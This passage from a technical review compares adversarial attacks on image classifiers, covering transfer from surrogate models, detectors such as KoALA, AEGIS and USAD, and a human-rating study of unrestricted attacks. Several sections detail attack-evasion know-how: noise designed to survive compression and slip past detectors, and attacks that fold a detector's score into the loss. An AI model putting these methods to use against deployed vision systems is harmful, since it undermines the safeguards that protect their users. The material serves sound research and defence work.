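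In the test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, Clean Feature Mixup produced the chosen label on the seven other ordinary models 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for a simpler attack that only raises the target class's logit. The simpler attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate itself, so poor transfer does not fully explain its lower rate. On four of the five defended models, Clean Feature Mixup succeeded less than 1% of the time.

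### Diffusion and recolouring attacks on unseen models

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, state that removing the pixel limit improves transfer, and tested norm-bounded, recolouring and diffusion attacks on the same 1,000 images. They used four surrogates, including Swin-B, a transformer, and Mixer-B, which belongs to a third family of networks. The table gives the average success rate on the ten models other than the surrogate, and the average LPIPS distance from the original when the surrogate was ResNet-50:

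| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DI-FGSM (norm-bounded) | 40.5% | 26.4% | 45.8% | 30.9% | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM (norm-bounded) | 48.7% | 32.6% | 55.1% | 25.4% | 0.136 |
| cAdv (colour) | 40.9% | 20.8% | 46.0% | 27.3% | 0.156 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 60.5% | 36.7% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 60.9% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 53.1% | 0.137 |
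| IDATA (diffusion) | 62.7% | 37.6% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 0.133 |

(The Inception-v3 averages are recalculated, because the published ones include the surrogate.)

The diffusion attacks transferred better than both norm-bounded attacks from all four surrogates, but the recolouring attack cAdv did not. Pan and colleagues did not test Natural Color Fool, which borrows colours from real scenes, so the table does not show whether realistic colours transfer any better.

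The advantage of diffusion attacks depends on the target model. With ResNet-50 as the source model, DI-FGSM averaged 72.3% and DiffAttack 73.9% on three older convolutional networks. On the other seven targets, mostly transformers, they averaged 26.8% and 55.3%.

Rankings also changed with the subject of the photographs. cAdv transferred 61.9% to 68.9% of the time on a collection of bird species, depending on the surrogate, but only 37.2% to 38.3% of the time on a collection of car models. A likely reason is that colour helps to identify a bird but is of little use in identifying the model of a car. With SENet-154 as the surrogate, cAdv's transfer rate was 21 percentage points higher than DiffAttack's on birds and 27 points lower on cars.

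DI-FGSM dates from 2019 and PI-FGSM from 2020. In the larger test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, even DIM, the method behind DI-FGSM, transferred to ordinary models slightly better than DiffAttack did, and OPS was more than 50 points ahead of DiffAttack.

DiffAttack's success rate when transferred from a ResNet-50 to a MobileNet-v2 was 77.1% in Pan and colleagues' test but 51.3% in Wang, Ge and colleagues' test. Different pretrained weights or attack settings could explain the gap. It is large enough that rates from two papers should not be compared unless some attack tested in both gives similar results.

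### IDATA

IDATA avoids the memory problem described earlier for diffusion attacks. It makes each denoising step exactly reversible, so it can recompute the intermediate states instead of storing them. The attack has four stages:

1. Compress the photograph and make two copies of the result, a and b. Run both through the first 20 of 50 noising steps.
2. Split the noisy copies into low and high frequencies, and add a change δ to the low frequencies only.
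3. Denoise both copies and decode them into pictures. Compute a loss that rewards misclassification by the surrogate and penalises LPIPS distance from the original.
4. Work back through the denoising steps to find the gradient, and update δ by 0.01 per value. Repeat 20 times.

The two copies make the process reversible because each step updates one copy at a time, using a noise prediction made from the other. The update leaves that other copy unchanged, so it can be used to make the same prediction again and subtract it. The step then mixes the copies slightly to keep them close, first with a′ = 0.93a + 0.07b and then with b′ = 0.93b + 0.07a′. If a is 1 and b is 2, a′ is 1.07 and b′ is 1.9349. Reversing the mixing gives b = (1.9349 − 0.07 × 1.07)/0.93 = 2, and a follows in the same way.

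The frequency split uses the Haar wavelet, which describes each 2 × 2 block by its overall level and three differences within it. A change to the low frequencies therefore raises or lowers all four values in a block together.

Pan and colleagues tested the two components separately:

| Reversible steps | Low frequencies only | Average transfer | LPIPS | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
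| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

Reversible steps cut memory use by almost two-thirds without reducing transfer. The frequency limit keeps the picture closer to the original but lowers transfer by two to three percentage points, even though Pan and colleagues present it as a way to improve transfer. IDATA's lead over the best earlier diffusion attack is small, at most 1.8 points for each of the four surrogates.

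Differences were larger on defended targets. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA succeeded against four adversarially trained networks 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.0% for ACA, 47.5% for DiffAttack and 29.5% for DI-FGSM.

### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the denoising altogether. Their attack uses only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. It encodes the photograph as a code z and adjusts z directly for 150 steps to minimise:

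−(average loss of the surrogate on random versions of D(z)) + 10 · (average excess over ε)

D(z) is the decoded picture. At each step, the attack resizes and crops it in four random ways, because the decoder's 256 × 256 output has to work after whatever resizing the target applies. The excess is the amount by which the change in a pixel value exceeds ε = 16/255, and it is zero for changes within that limit. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the accumulated change to z, which removes small artefacts.

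The attack penalises changes beyond ε rather than forbidding them. A hard limit would be awkward, because clipping the picture and encoding it again would disturb the code. But the penalty is weak. If every value in the picture were 10/255 over the limit, the penalty would be about 0.39. Cutting the surrogate's probability for the correct class by a third raises the loss by slightly more than that, so the attack gains by exceeding the limit.

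The Latent Transfer Attack, built on ResNet-50, transferred to eight other ordinary models 88.7% of the time on average. P2FA, a norm-bounded attack on the surrogate's internal features, averaged 81.3%, and DiffAttack averaged 45.9%. The Latent Transfer Attack's advantage over P2FA came from transformers, such as ViT, where it reached 71.3% and P2FA reached 39.4%. P2FA was slightly better on the four convolutional targets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the Latent Transfer Attack averaged more than 98%.

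The comparison with P2FA is unequal because the Latent Transfer Attack exceeded the limit that P2FA kept to. Shaar and colleagues report PSNR, a similarity measure based on the average squared change, with higher values for closer images. If no value moves by more than 16/255, PSNR cannot be below 24.05 decibels. The attack averaged 22.26 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. On VGG-16 it averaged 18.75, or about 29/255, so its best transfer came with its largest changes. Raising ε from 4/255 to 32/255 hardly affected its success rate, which also suggests that the penalty has little effect.

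Shaar and colleagues also did not compare their attack with OPS. A rough comparison is reasonable because both they and Wang, Ge and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to attack seven of the same ordinary architectures, and P2FA's results in the two tests are mostly within a few points of each other. OPS did better than Shaar and colleagues' attack on all seven, averaging 96.5% against 87.6%, while staying within the norm limit.

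Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to smoothness. Their changes contain mostly low frequencies, which they expect different networks to treat alike, whereas pixel attacks rely more on fine noise. But when they blurred the changes more strongly, transfer fell from 97.8% to 82.3%. Blurring also makes a change smaller, so this drop does not rule out their explanation. Together with the loss caused by IDATA's frequency limit, however, it suggests that the size of the change matters at least as much as its smoothness.

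### Adversarially trained surrogates

A norm-bounded attacker can also improve transfer by choosing a better surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built a collection of 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They took four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and used both versions of each. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and the table shows how many of the attacked images the targets still classified correctly:

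| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Examples from adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues see this as a risk to everyone who uses image models, because each adversarially trained model with public parameters gives attackers a better surrogate. They suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on similar features and therefore share weaknesses. But all their adversarially trained models were trained with the same method, which may have made them unusually alike.

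The result casts doubt on many tests of defended models. An attack built on an ordinary surrogate does poorly against an adversarially trained target, but part of the target's apparent robustness disappears when the attacker switches surrogates. Wang, Ge and colleagues found something similar with DRA, a method that fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data more closely. DRA raised the error rate of their adversarially trained target to 70.8%, higher than OPS did.

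### Whether unrestricted attacks transfer better

The published figures do not show that unrestricted attacks generally transfer better than norm-bounded ones. Diffusion attacks clearly beat the norm-bounded methods of 2019 and 2020, especially on transformers. But OPS, a norm-bounded method, transfers better than DiffAttack on every target they share, and better than the Latent Transfer Attack on every ordinary target they share.

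These tests also do not settle whether norm-bounded attacks are better, because nobody matched the perturbation budgets. The two kinds of attack change an image in different ways, so which change is smaller depends on the measure. In the tests by Shaar and colleagues on ResNet-50, P2FA made smaller changes than DiffAttack according to PSNR (26.9 against 23.3 decibels) but larger ones according to LPIPS (0.23 against 0.12). In the table from Pan and colleagues, ACA's LPIPS distance is more than two and a half times that of DI-FGSM, so some of ACA's better transfer may come from changing the picture more.

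The ResNet-50 column in that table comes closest to a matched test, because DI-FGSM, PI-FGSM, DiffAttack and IDATA all have LPIPS distances between 0.133 and 0.143. At that distance, the two diffusion attacks transferred 12 to 22 points better than the two norm-bounded attacks. However, IDATA has an advantage on this measure because it minimises LPIPS directly, while the norm-bounded attacks do not. Wang, Ge and colleagues reported success rates but no similarity scores, so it is unclear whether OPS would keep its lead at the same LPIPS distance.

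A conclusive test would run OPS and the diffusion attacks at several strengths on the same surrogates and targets, and plot transfer against both pixel and perceptual distance. It would also give the diffusion attacks the random transformations that OPS uses, since these don't require a norm limit.

### Transfer of pasted and swapped benign content

There is much less evidence about transfer for attacks whose finished images contain benign content. The SNAFUE success rates given earlier all come from the network used to find the patches, so they don't measure how well the patches would work on another network.

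Qraitem and colleagues found that logo and text artifacts chosen on one vision-language model also worked on others. The models may have learned the same associations from similar web data. By the same reasoning, a patch should transfer to other networks trained on ImageNet if it exploits a bias in ImageNet, but not if it exploits a quirk of a single network. Testing SNAFUE's successful patches on a second network would help distinguish these cases.

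The attacker in the frequency experiments used no surrogate. Fine detail from ordinary photographs produced the average error rates given earlier, 25.7% to 39.0%, within the same 16/255 budget. These rates are close to the 34.3% for ten steps with momentum in the first table, although the networks were different.

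## Tests against automated detectors

An adversarial example built on a surrogate may have to pass a detector before it reaches the target. The few direct comparisons suggest that patches, colour changes and deformations are somewhat harder to detect than norm-bounded noise. The evidence is limited because many published detectors have been tested only on such noise.

### How often an alarm is correct

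The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Someone who has to act on the alarms also needs to know what share of the flagged inputs are adversarial, which depends on how common attacks are.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) tests a detector on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each in an original and an attacked version. It reports that the detector handled 4,035 attacked versions correctly and 260 originals incorrectly, which gives a true positive rate of 80.7% and a false positive rate of 5.2%. About 94% of the alarms were therefore correct, but that share is high partly because half of the test images were adversarial. If a website received 100,000 images, of which 100 were adversarial, the detector would flag about 81 of those and about 5,195 benign images at the same rates, so fewer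 than 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random benign input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

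### What could give an attack away

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) lists several kinds of evidence that detectors use: the classifier's confidence, the stability of its answer when the image changes slightly, its internal activations, and high-frequency artefacts. Other detectors check whether the objects in an image fit the scene. If an attack has not been tested against these detectors, the likely result has to be inferred from how the attack works.

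Feature squeezing is a well-known stability test. It simplifies the image, by smoothing it or using fewer colour levels, and checks whether the prediction changes. Squeezing often removes faint noise, but a pasted traffic light remains recognisable, so the wrong label it causes should usually persist. Smooth colour changes and diffusion edits that alter whole shapes should also survive. Squeezing does little to a rotated image either, but turning it a few degrees further may restore the correct label.

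Other detectors record how a network's neurons respond to benign images and flag unusual patterns. Optimised noise can produce combinations of activations that ordinary photographs do not. A pasted object may be harder to flag, because it produces the activations of a real object and many ordinary photographs show two objects. SNAFUE's patches may be easier to catch, because SNAFUE picks natural images whose activations resemble those of synthetic adversarial patches. A detector trained on the synthetic patches might therefore recognise the natural ones too. Colourisation and diffusion models learn from real photographs, which should keep their output closer to normal, although the attacker's optimisation pushes it away.

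Frequency content is most useful for detecting pixel noise, which adds fine detail even to smooth areas such as a clear sky. A pasted photograph has normal frequencies inside it, but its straight border adds sharp edges. Bhattad and colleagues found that their colour attack, cAdv, makes smooth, low-frequency changes, while their texture attack, tAdv, makes high-frequency ones. They also noticed that cAdv creates blobs where the colour changes but the brightness does not. In natural images most colour changes occur along edges, so a detector could look for these blobs. An attack made with a diffusion model may leave traces across the whole picture, but a harmless edit made with the same model would leave them too.

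A mismatch between objects and scene should be most useful against pasted content. A traffic light beside a bee is odd however confident the network is. Noise and recolouring add no object, although the wrong label may itself be out of place in the scene. Logos and text can appear almost anywhere, so they are harder to catch this way. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, add that such detectors are often expensive to run and depend heavily on the dataset. (A vision-language model can also act as a screen for altered images.)

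### Colour and texture changes after filtering

Bhattad and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, passed the images through several filters, and measured how often the attack still worked:

| Filter | Fast gradient sign, many steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack | stAdv (deformation) | cAdv (colour) | tAdv (texture) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 12.7% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
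| 5 bits per colour value | 86.7% | 30.5% | 29.3% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| 4 bits per colour value | 28.6% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| Smoothing, 2 × 2 | 34.3% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 34.3% | 54.9% |
| Smoothing, 3 × 3 | 21.6% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
| Non-local smoothing | 29.3% | 18.5% | 26.7% | 54.6% | 40.6% |

These figures bear on detection because a detector that compares the labels before and after filtering will miss any attack that survives the filter. They are not detection rates, however, and calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how often the filters change the labels of benign images.

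cAdv survived JPEG compression more than three times as often as the two noise attacks. Its advantage depended on the filter, and it did no better than the many-step noise attack under 2 × 2 smoothing. With 5 bits, each colour value has 32 levels about 8/255 apart, and most of the many-step noise survived. With 4 bits, the levels are 17/255 apart and most of it failed.

The figures in the table are labelled misclassification rates, but they apparently count only the attacker's chosen label. An image that changes from one wrong label to another would then count as a failed attack. Carlini and Wagner's method also searches for the smallest change that works, which makes its examples easy to undo. cAdv continues after reaching the target label, until the confidence stabilises. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much each attack changes the image. Giving cAdv more freedom over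 colour raised its survival rate under JPEG compression to 52.3%, but made the images somewhat less realistic.

### Noise that takes effect after compression

An attacker can also design norm-bounded noise to survive compression. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, use compression and resizing to trigger the attack. The standard version keeps the total change within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and works in two stages:

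1. A generator network produces noise that still fools a classifier after resizing and JPEG compression. This noise is mostly low-frequency.
2. An optimiser adds fine noise that brings the image's internal features back towards those of the original. Compression and resizing later remove much of this fine noise.

A detector that examines the full-size file therefore receives an image that behaves almost normally, but the classifier receives a smaller, compressed copy that fools it. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained models labelled 84.3% of the images correctly on average, and ordinary models 63.0%. After preprocessing, the attack's average success rate against robust models reached 96.3%. The images also evaded one published detector 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as the attacks that Zou and colleagues used for comparison.

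The second stage disguises the attack but makes it slightly weaker. Without that stage, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time in one set of tests, but models gave the correct label before preprocessing only 7.2% of the time. Zou and colleagues also built a version with no limit on the fine noise. This version disguises the attack better, and its perturbations can fall outside the norm ball.

Running the detector on the same resized, compressed copy that the classifier receives would remove most of the disguise's benefit. Feature squeezing might also work, since it tests the kind of step at which the label changes.

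### A detector tested on both kinds of attack

Boughdiri and colleagues tested AEGIS on both norm-bounded and other attacks, using 64 × 64 photographs, so its results on the two kinds can be compared directly. Its first stage is a network trained to distinguish benign images from five types of attack. The second stage makes ten altered copies of the input, for instance by flipping, warping, blurring or compressing it. It then measures how often the label changes, how much the internal features vary and how uncertain the predictions are. A final classifier turns these measurements into a verdict and an estimate of its own uncertainty.

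| Attack | Used to train the first stage? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign method | Yes | 96.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | 94.2% |
| Patch | Yes | 91.0% |
| Functional (such as a change of texture or material) | Yes | 89.4% |
| Geometric (such as rotation or warping) | Yes | 88.3% |
| Projected gradient descent combined with a geometric change | Not in combination | 86.5% |
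| AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool | No | About 84–86% |

Among the attacks used in training, the detector scored 3 to 8 points lower on those outside the norm ball than on those inside it. It scored lower still on the attacks in the last row, which make small optimised changes to pixels and were not used in training. Training on an attack therefore mattered at least as much as whether the attack was norm-bounded.

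The test also has no control set of benign images with the same rotations, patches and changes of texture as the adversarial examples. Without this control, a network trained on rotated adversarial examples could learn to recognise rotation and then flag benign photographs that are rotated. It is also unclear how the final classifier learned its categories. Boughdiri and colleagues say that it trained only on benign images, yet it sorts inputs into six categories, five of which are types of attack.

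### Detectors that depend on small changes

Li and Shoukry's detector, KoALA, compares an image's features with the average features of each class using two measures. KL divergence responds to many small differences, while the other measure counts the unusually large ones, meaning those above a threshold. For example, if the differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, their average is 0.04, and with the threshold at three-quarters of that average, or 0.03, only the last one counts. KoALA flags the image when the two measures match it to different classes.

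Li and Shoukry prove that a limited change in the features cannot fool both measures if the classes are far enough apart. In their test, 3,345 of the 5,000 photographs met this condition, and KoALA handled all of them correctly. But the condition depends on the true class, so a defender cannot check it for an incoming image.

An improved version, KoALA⁺, has a headline true positive rate of 97%, but that figure also counts attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Li and Shoukry found that, among images the detector had accepted and labelled correctly before the attack, it flagged 71.3% after they were attacked with projected gradient descent.

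Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, detect attacks using the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores. If the scores change only gradually as the image changes, a small perturbation cannot move an image far past the boundary between two classes. Suppose the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. An attack within this budget that changes the label then leaves the image with a margin of at most 1. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 1 or less will catch all such attacks, whatever method produced them.

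The test also rejects benign images with small margins. For most ordinary networks, nobody can calculate a useful limit on how fast the scores change, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of them. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, they caught all the attacks on a vision transformer while rejecting 3.6% of benign images. But on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of benign images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%.

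*USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) tests a batch of inputs instead of a single one. It compares the batch's features with those of known benign images using two statistics. One measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and the other measures how they vary when random noise is added to each image. The method combines the two statistics and sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two groups of images together and recalculating the combined value. Under the test's assumptions, a benign batch from the same source raises an alarm at most 5% of the time.

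USAD detected every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked by projected gradient descent at 4/255, while the best earlier method detected 75.2%. Detection gets harder when most of the batch is benign. In batches of 50 with ten adversarial examples, USAD raised an alarm 35.0% of the time, and the spread statistic alone did so 77.8% of the time. A website that receives 100,000 benign images a day would run 2,000 tests on batches of 50 and could expect up to about 100 false alarms. The method works better against an attacker who sends many adversarial examples close together than against one who sends a single carefully made image.

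| Detector | Norm-bounded attacks tested | Other attacks tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KoALA | ℓ∞, at 2/255 and 4/255 | None |
| Lipschitz-margin detector | ℓ2 | None claimed within its guarantee |
| USAD | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 | None in the main tests |
| AEGIS | Several, including projected gradient descent | Patch, functional and geometric |

The first three detectors all rely on the attack either making a small change or leaving the image near a class boundary, but a pasted object need not do either. The traffic light beside the bee gave the network 97% confidence in "fly", which suggests that the image was far from a class boundary. The 40 × 40 patch described earlier changes the image by more than 40 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attacks outside their budget, though they cite CrossCert (2024), which extends a different kind of certified detection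 to patches.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors by designing attacks against them. A high detection rate against standard attacks is weak evidence of security, because an attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and fool the classifier and the detector at once.

Zhou and colleagues attacked USAD with projected gradient descent, raising the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. USAD's detection rate fell from 100% to 81.8% on batches of ten images, but was still 99.8% on batches of 20. The spread statistic was much easier to defeat on its own, with its detection rate falling from 100% to 18.6% with ten images and to 61.4% with 50. It seems harder for an attacker to change how the features respond to random noise while keeping the image adversarial. All of these attacks had to stay within 4/255,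 so the results do not show what an attacker could do under a looser limit.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. They asked whether a detector built for one network can be adapted when its owner replaces that network, and adapting it usually worked better than training a new detector. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of their detector, and where their proof applies, no attack within the budget can evade it. The results for AEGIS include no attack designed to evade the detector. Li and Shoukry plotted how an attack on both of KoALA's measures changes the features, but did not report a separate detection rate for that attack.

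### Direct tests on combined content

Few experiments have tested detectors directly on combined-content examples. In one, the blending experiment described earlier, classifiers designed to reject unlikely images caught blended digits but missed blended photographs.

Another test concerns image-scaling attacks, which hide one picture inside a larger one so that it appears when software shrinks the file. Zou and colleagues applied Decamouflage, a detection method for these attacks, to one example. Simple filters exposed the hidden picture, and the frequency spectrum had several bright central points where a benign image has one. The same checks found nothing unusual in Zou and colleagues' own norm-bounded example. The combined-content image was easier to detect in this comparison, but one example of each type is too few to estimate a detection rate.

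Of the attacks used to test the four detectors in the table, the patches used on AEGIS are the closest to a copy/paste attack. However, their optimised contents may leave traces that a natural photograph lacks. SNAFUE's successful patches would make a better test. As a control, the experimenter would also need to paste natural images of the same size that leave the label unchanged. If the detector flags both groups equally often, it has learned to recognise pasting and would produce many false alarms on a website full of memes and advertisements.

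## Ratings and contests judged by people

Researchers have asked people to name the object in an adversarial example, say whether the picture looks edited, or compare it with the original. An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, someone who sees a bright red lizard can name the animal and still know that the picture is edited.

Claims that unrestricted attacks are imperceptible often rest on weak evidence. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that many papers never assessed how their images look, or relied on automatic scores. Papers that used human raters typically left out safeguards such as attention checks or a sample-size calculation. The team designed SCOOTER ("Systemizing Confusion Over Observations To Evaluate Realness"), a procedure for running studies with human raters, and used it to test six published attacks.

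### A definition with three conditions

Fazlija and colleagues start with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker turns it into x′ by a method that is not defined by an ℓp limit on the pixels. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. *Semantic preservation*: the label that people most often give x′ is the same as the one they most often give x.
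2. *Attack success*: the model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. *Δ-imperceptibility*: altered images look about as real to people as unaltered ones, within a tolerance Δ.

If R is a person's rating of how real an image looks and E is the average, the third condition is:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

An altered picture is compared with other images from the same source rather than with ideal photographs. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small and badly lit, and an altered picture may have the same flaws. The definition excludes pictures generated from scratch, because they have no original, but it allows limits on a latent code.

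The third condition makes this definition much narrower than the unrestricted threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, which allows obvious editing. An image of a bee with a traffic light pasted beside it can meet the first two conditions but fail the third. Because the third condition compares averages, it describes an attack as a whole better than it describes any single image.

### How the ratings worked

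Fazlija and colleagues used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 as the target model. They chose it because small pixel changes rarely fool it, so an attack has to change the image more noticeably.

The images came from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. Those that showed no ImageNet object or more than one were removed, which avoids the label ambiguity of many copy/paste experiments. From the rest, the images that the model labelled correctly with the most confidence were selected and checked by hand for watermarks, borders and colour filters, leaving 2,966. Every attack tried to alter all of these images, and only the successful results went to the raters.

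The study was completed online by 346 people, each rating the results of one attack. They first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered images, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). These images were selected at random, so a participant would rarely see both versions of the same photograph. Six further images served as attention checks.

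An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sets of images look equally real. Suppose altered images really score half a point lower, but only five people rate them. The ratings may vary so much that the test finds no significant difference. If researchers took that as proof that the alterations were imperceptible, attacks would appear most successful in the smallest and noisiest studies.

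Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by more than 0.2 points unless the data show otherwise. They used one test to rule out that altered images score more than 0.2 above unaltered ones, and another to rule out that they score more than 0.2 below. An attack passes only if both p-values are under 0.05. They also used a statistical model to account for participants rating different images.

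The team based the margin of 0.2 on the ratings themselves. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating for unaltered images. In the experiment with the widest spread, these averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, so chance alone could move a group's average almost 0.2 from the middle of that range.

### None of the attacks passed

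The table lists the attacks from the least to the most obviously edited. AdvPP, the only one not described earlier, uses a diffusion model to generate images that mislead the classifier but stay close in meaning to the original.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images, mean rating | Unaltered images, mean rating | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
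| Hosseini and Poovendran (hue and saturation) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colours of segments) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the 0.2 margin. For every attack, a one-sided equivalence test gave a p-value of about 1 for the null hypothesis that altered images score more than 0.2 below unaltered ones. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove a difference, but a p-value this close to 1 means that the opposite one-sided test would give a p-value near 0. The ratings are therefore strong evidence that the gaps exceed 0.2.

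Natural Color Fool worked most often but looked the most edited, while AdvPP looked the least edited but rarely worked. The other attacks do not show a simple trade-off between success and looking unedited. ACA worked more often than cAdv and looked less edited, and the hue and saturation shift, the oldest and simplest method, got a better average rating than four of the other five.

Each attack succeeded on a different set of images, so their ratings are harder to compare. The ratings for Natural Color Fool cover nearly all 2,966 photographs, but those for AdvPP cover only about 241, probably ones that needed little change to fool the model. It would be fairer to compare the attacks on photographs where all six succeeded.

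Unaltered images also received lower ratings in two of the experiments, averaging 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.72 in the ACA one, compared with 0.92 or more in the others. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. People apparently became less sure of the real images when the altered ones were harder to spot. For this reason, Fazlija and colleagues treat ACA and the hue and saturation shift as about equally good, even though the shift was rated higher.

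Natural Color Fool often spread strong colour over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches of it. DiffAttack made some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged written text. ACA in effect produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly.

The study did not ask participants to name the objects, so it tests the third condition of the definition but not the first. ACA's success rate therefore has the same weakness here as in the earlier white-box test.

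The task also tested the images much more strictly than ordinary viewing would. Participants had just studied examples of edited images, knew to look for more, and could earn a place on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less. The results refute the claim that people cannot tell these images from real ones, but they do not show how often an unsuspecting viewer would notice anything wrong.

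### Automatic scores and GPT-4o

A full study of one attack costs about £215, so a cheaper substitute for human raters would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues tried eight automatic measures of image quality and GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. To combine the eight measures, they ranked the six attacks on each one and gave 5 points for first place, down to 0 for last. GPT-4o rated each image separately on the same scale as the participants, with instructions based on theirs.

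| Attack | Mean human rating | Points from quality measures (of 40) | Mean GPT-4o rating | Rated as modified by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | −1.06 | 21 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 19 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 31 | −1.50 | 94.7% |

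The quality measures nearly reversed the human order. They ranked Natural Color Fool first by a wide margin, although people found it the most obviously edited, and ranked AdvPP and ACA last. The number of images may partly explain this. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the features of a whole set of altered images with those of the originals, and it tends to be larger for small sets. Except for cAdv, its ranking of the attacks exactly matched their order by number of images produced.

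Measures that compare each altered image with its own original avoid this problem, but they also did poorly. The team tested 15 of them, including LPIPS and SSIM, against the average human rating of each image, and none worked across all six attacks. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement) for the hue and saturation shift, and between −0.06 and 0.27 for the other five attacks.

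Some of this weakness comes from the small number of ratings per image. Fifty participants who each rate 50 altered images produce 2,500 ratings, which is only about two per image for DiffAttack and ACA. That is enough to estimate an attack's average rating but not to rank individual images, so even an excellent measure would correlate poorly with the ratings. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), the team's earlier plan, called for 690 people per attack and at least ten ratings per image. But AdvPP's images got about ten ratings each, and the best measure still reached only 0.10 for them.

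GPT-4o ranked the attacks more like the human raters did. It reliably flagged images from four attacks, but it rated fewer than a third of AdvPP's images as modified and, on average, considered them slightly more likely to be real than not. It also gave 95.8% of the unaltered images a positive rating. Using it to check all 2,966 results of a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90.

This makes GPT-4o useful for rejecting a claim that an attack is imperceptible, but not for confirming one. It would be less useful as a detector on a website, because it checked for editing of any kind and the researchers had removed ordinary pictures with filters, watermarks or coloured borders. It would probably flag many harmless edits in photographs from social media. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o on AdvPP's images.

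### Visibility and transfer

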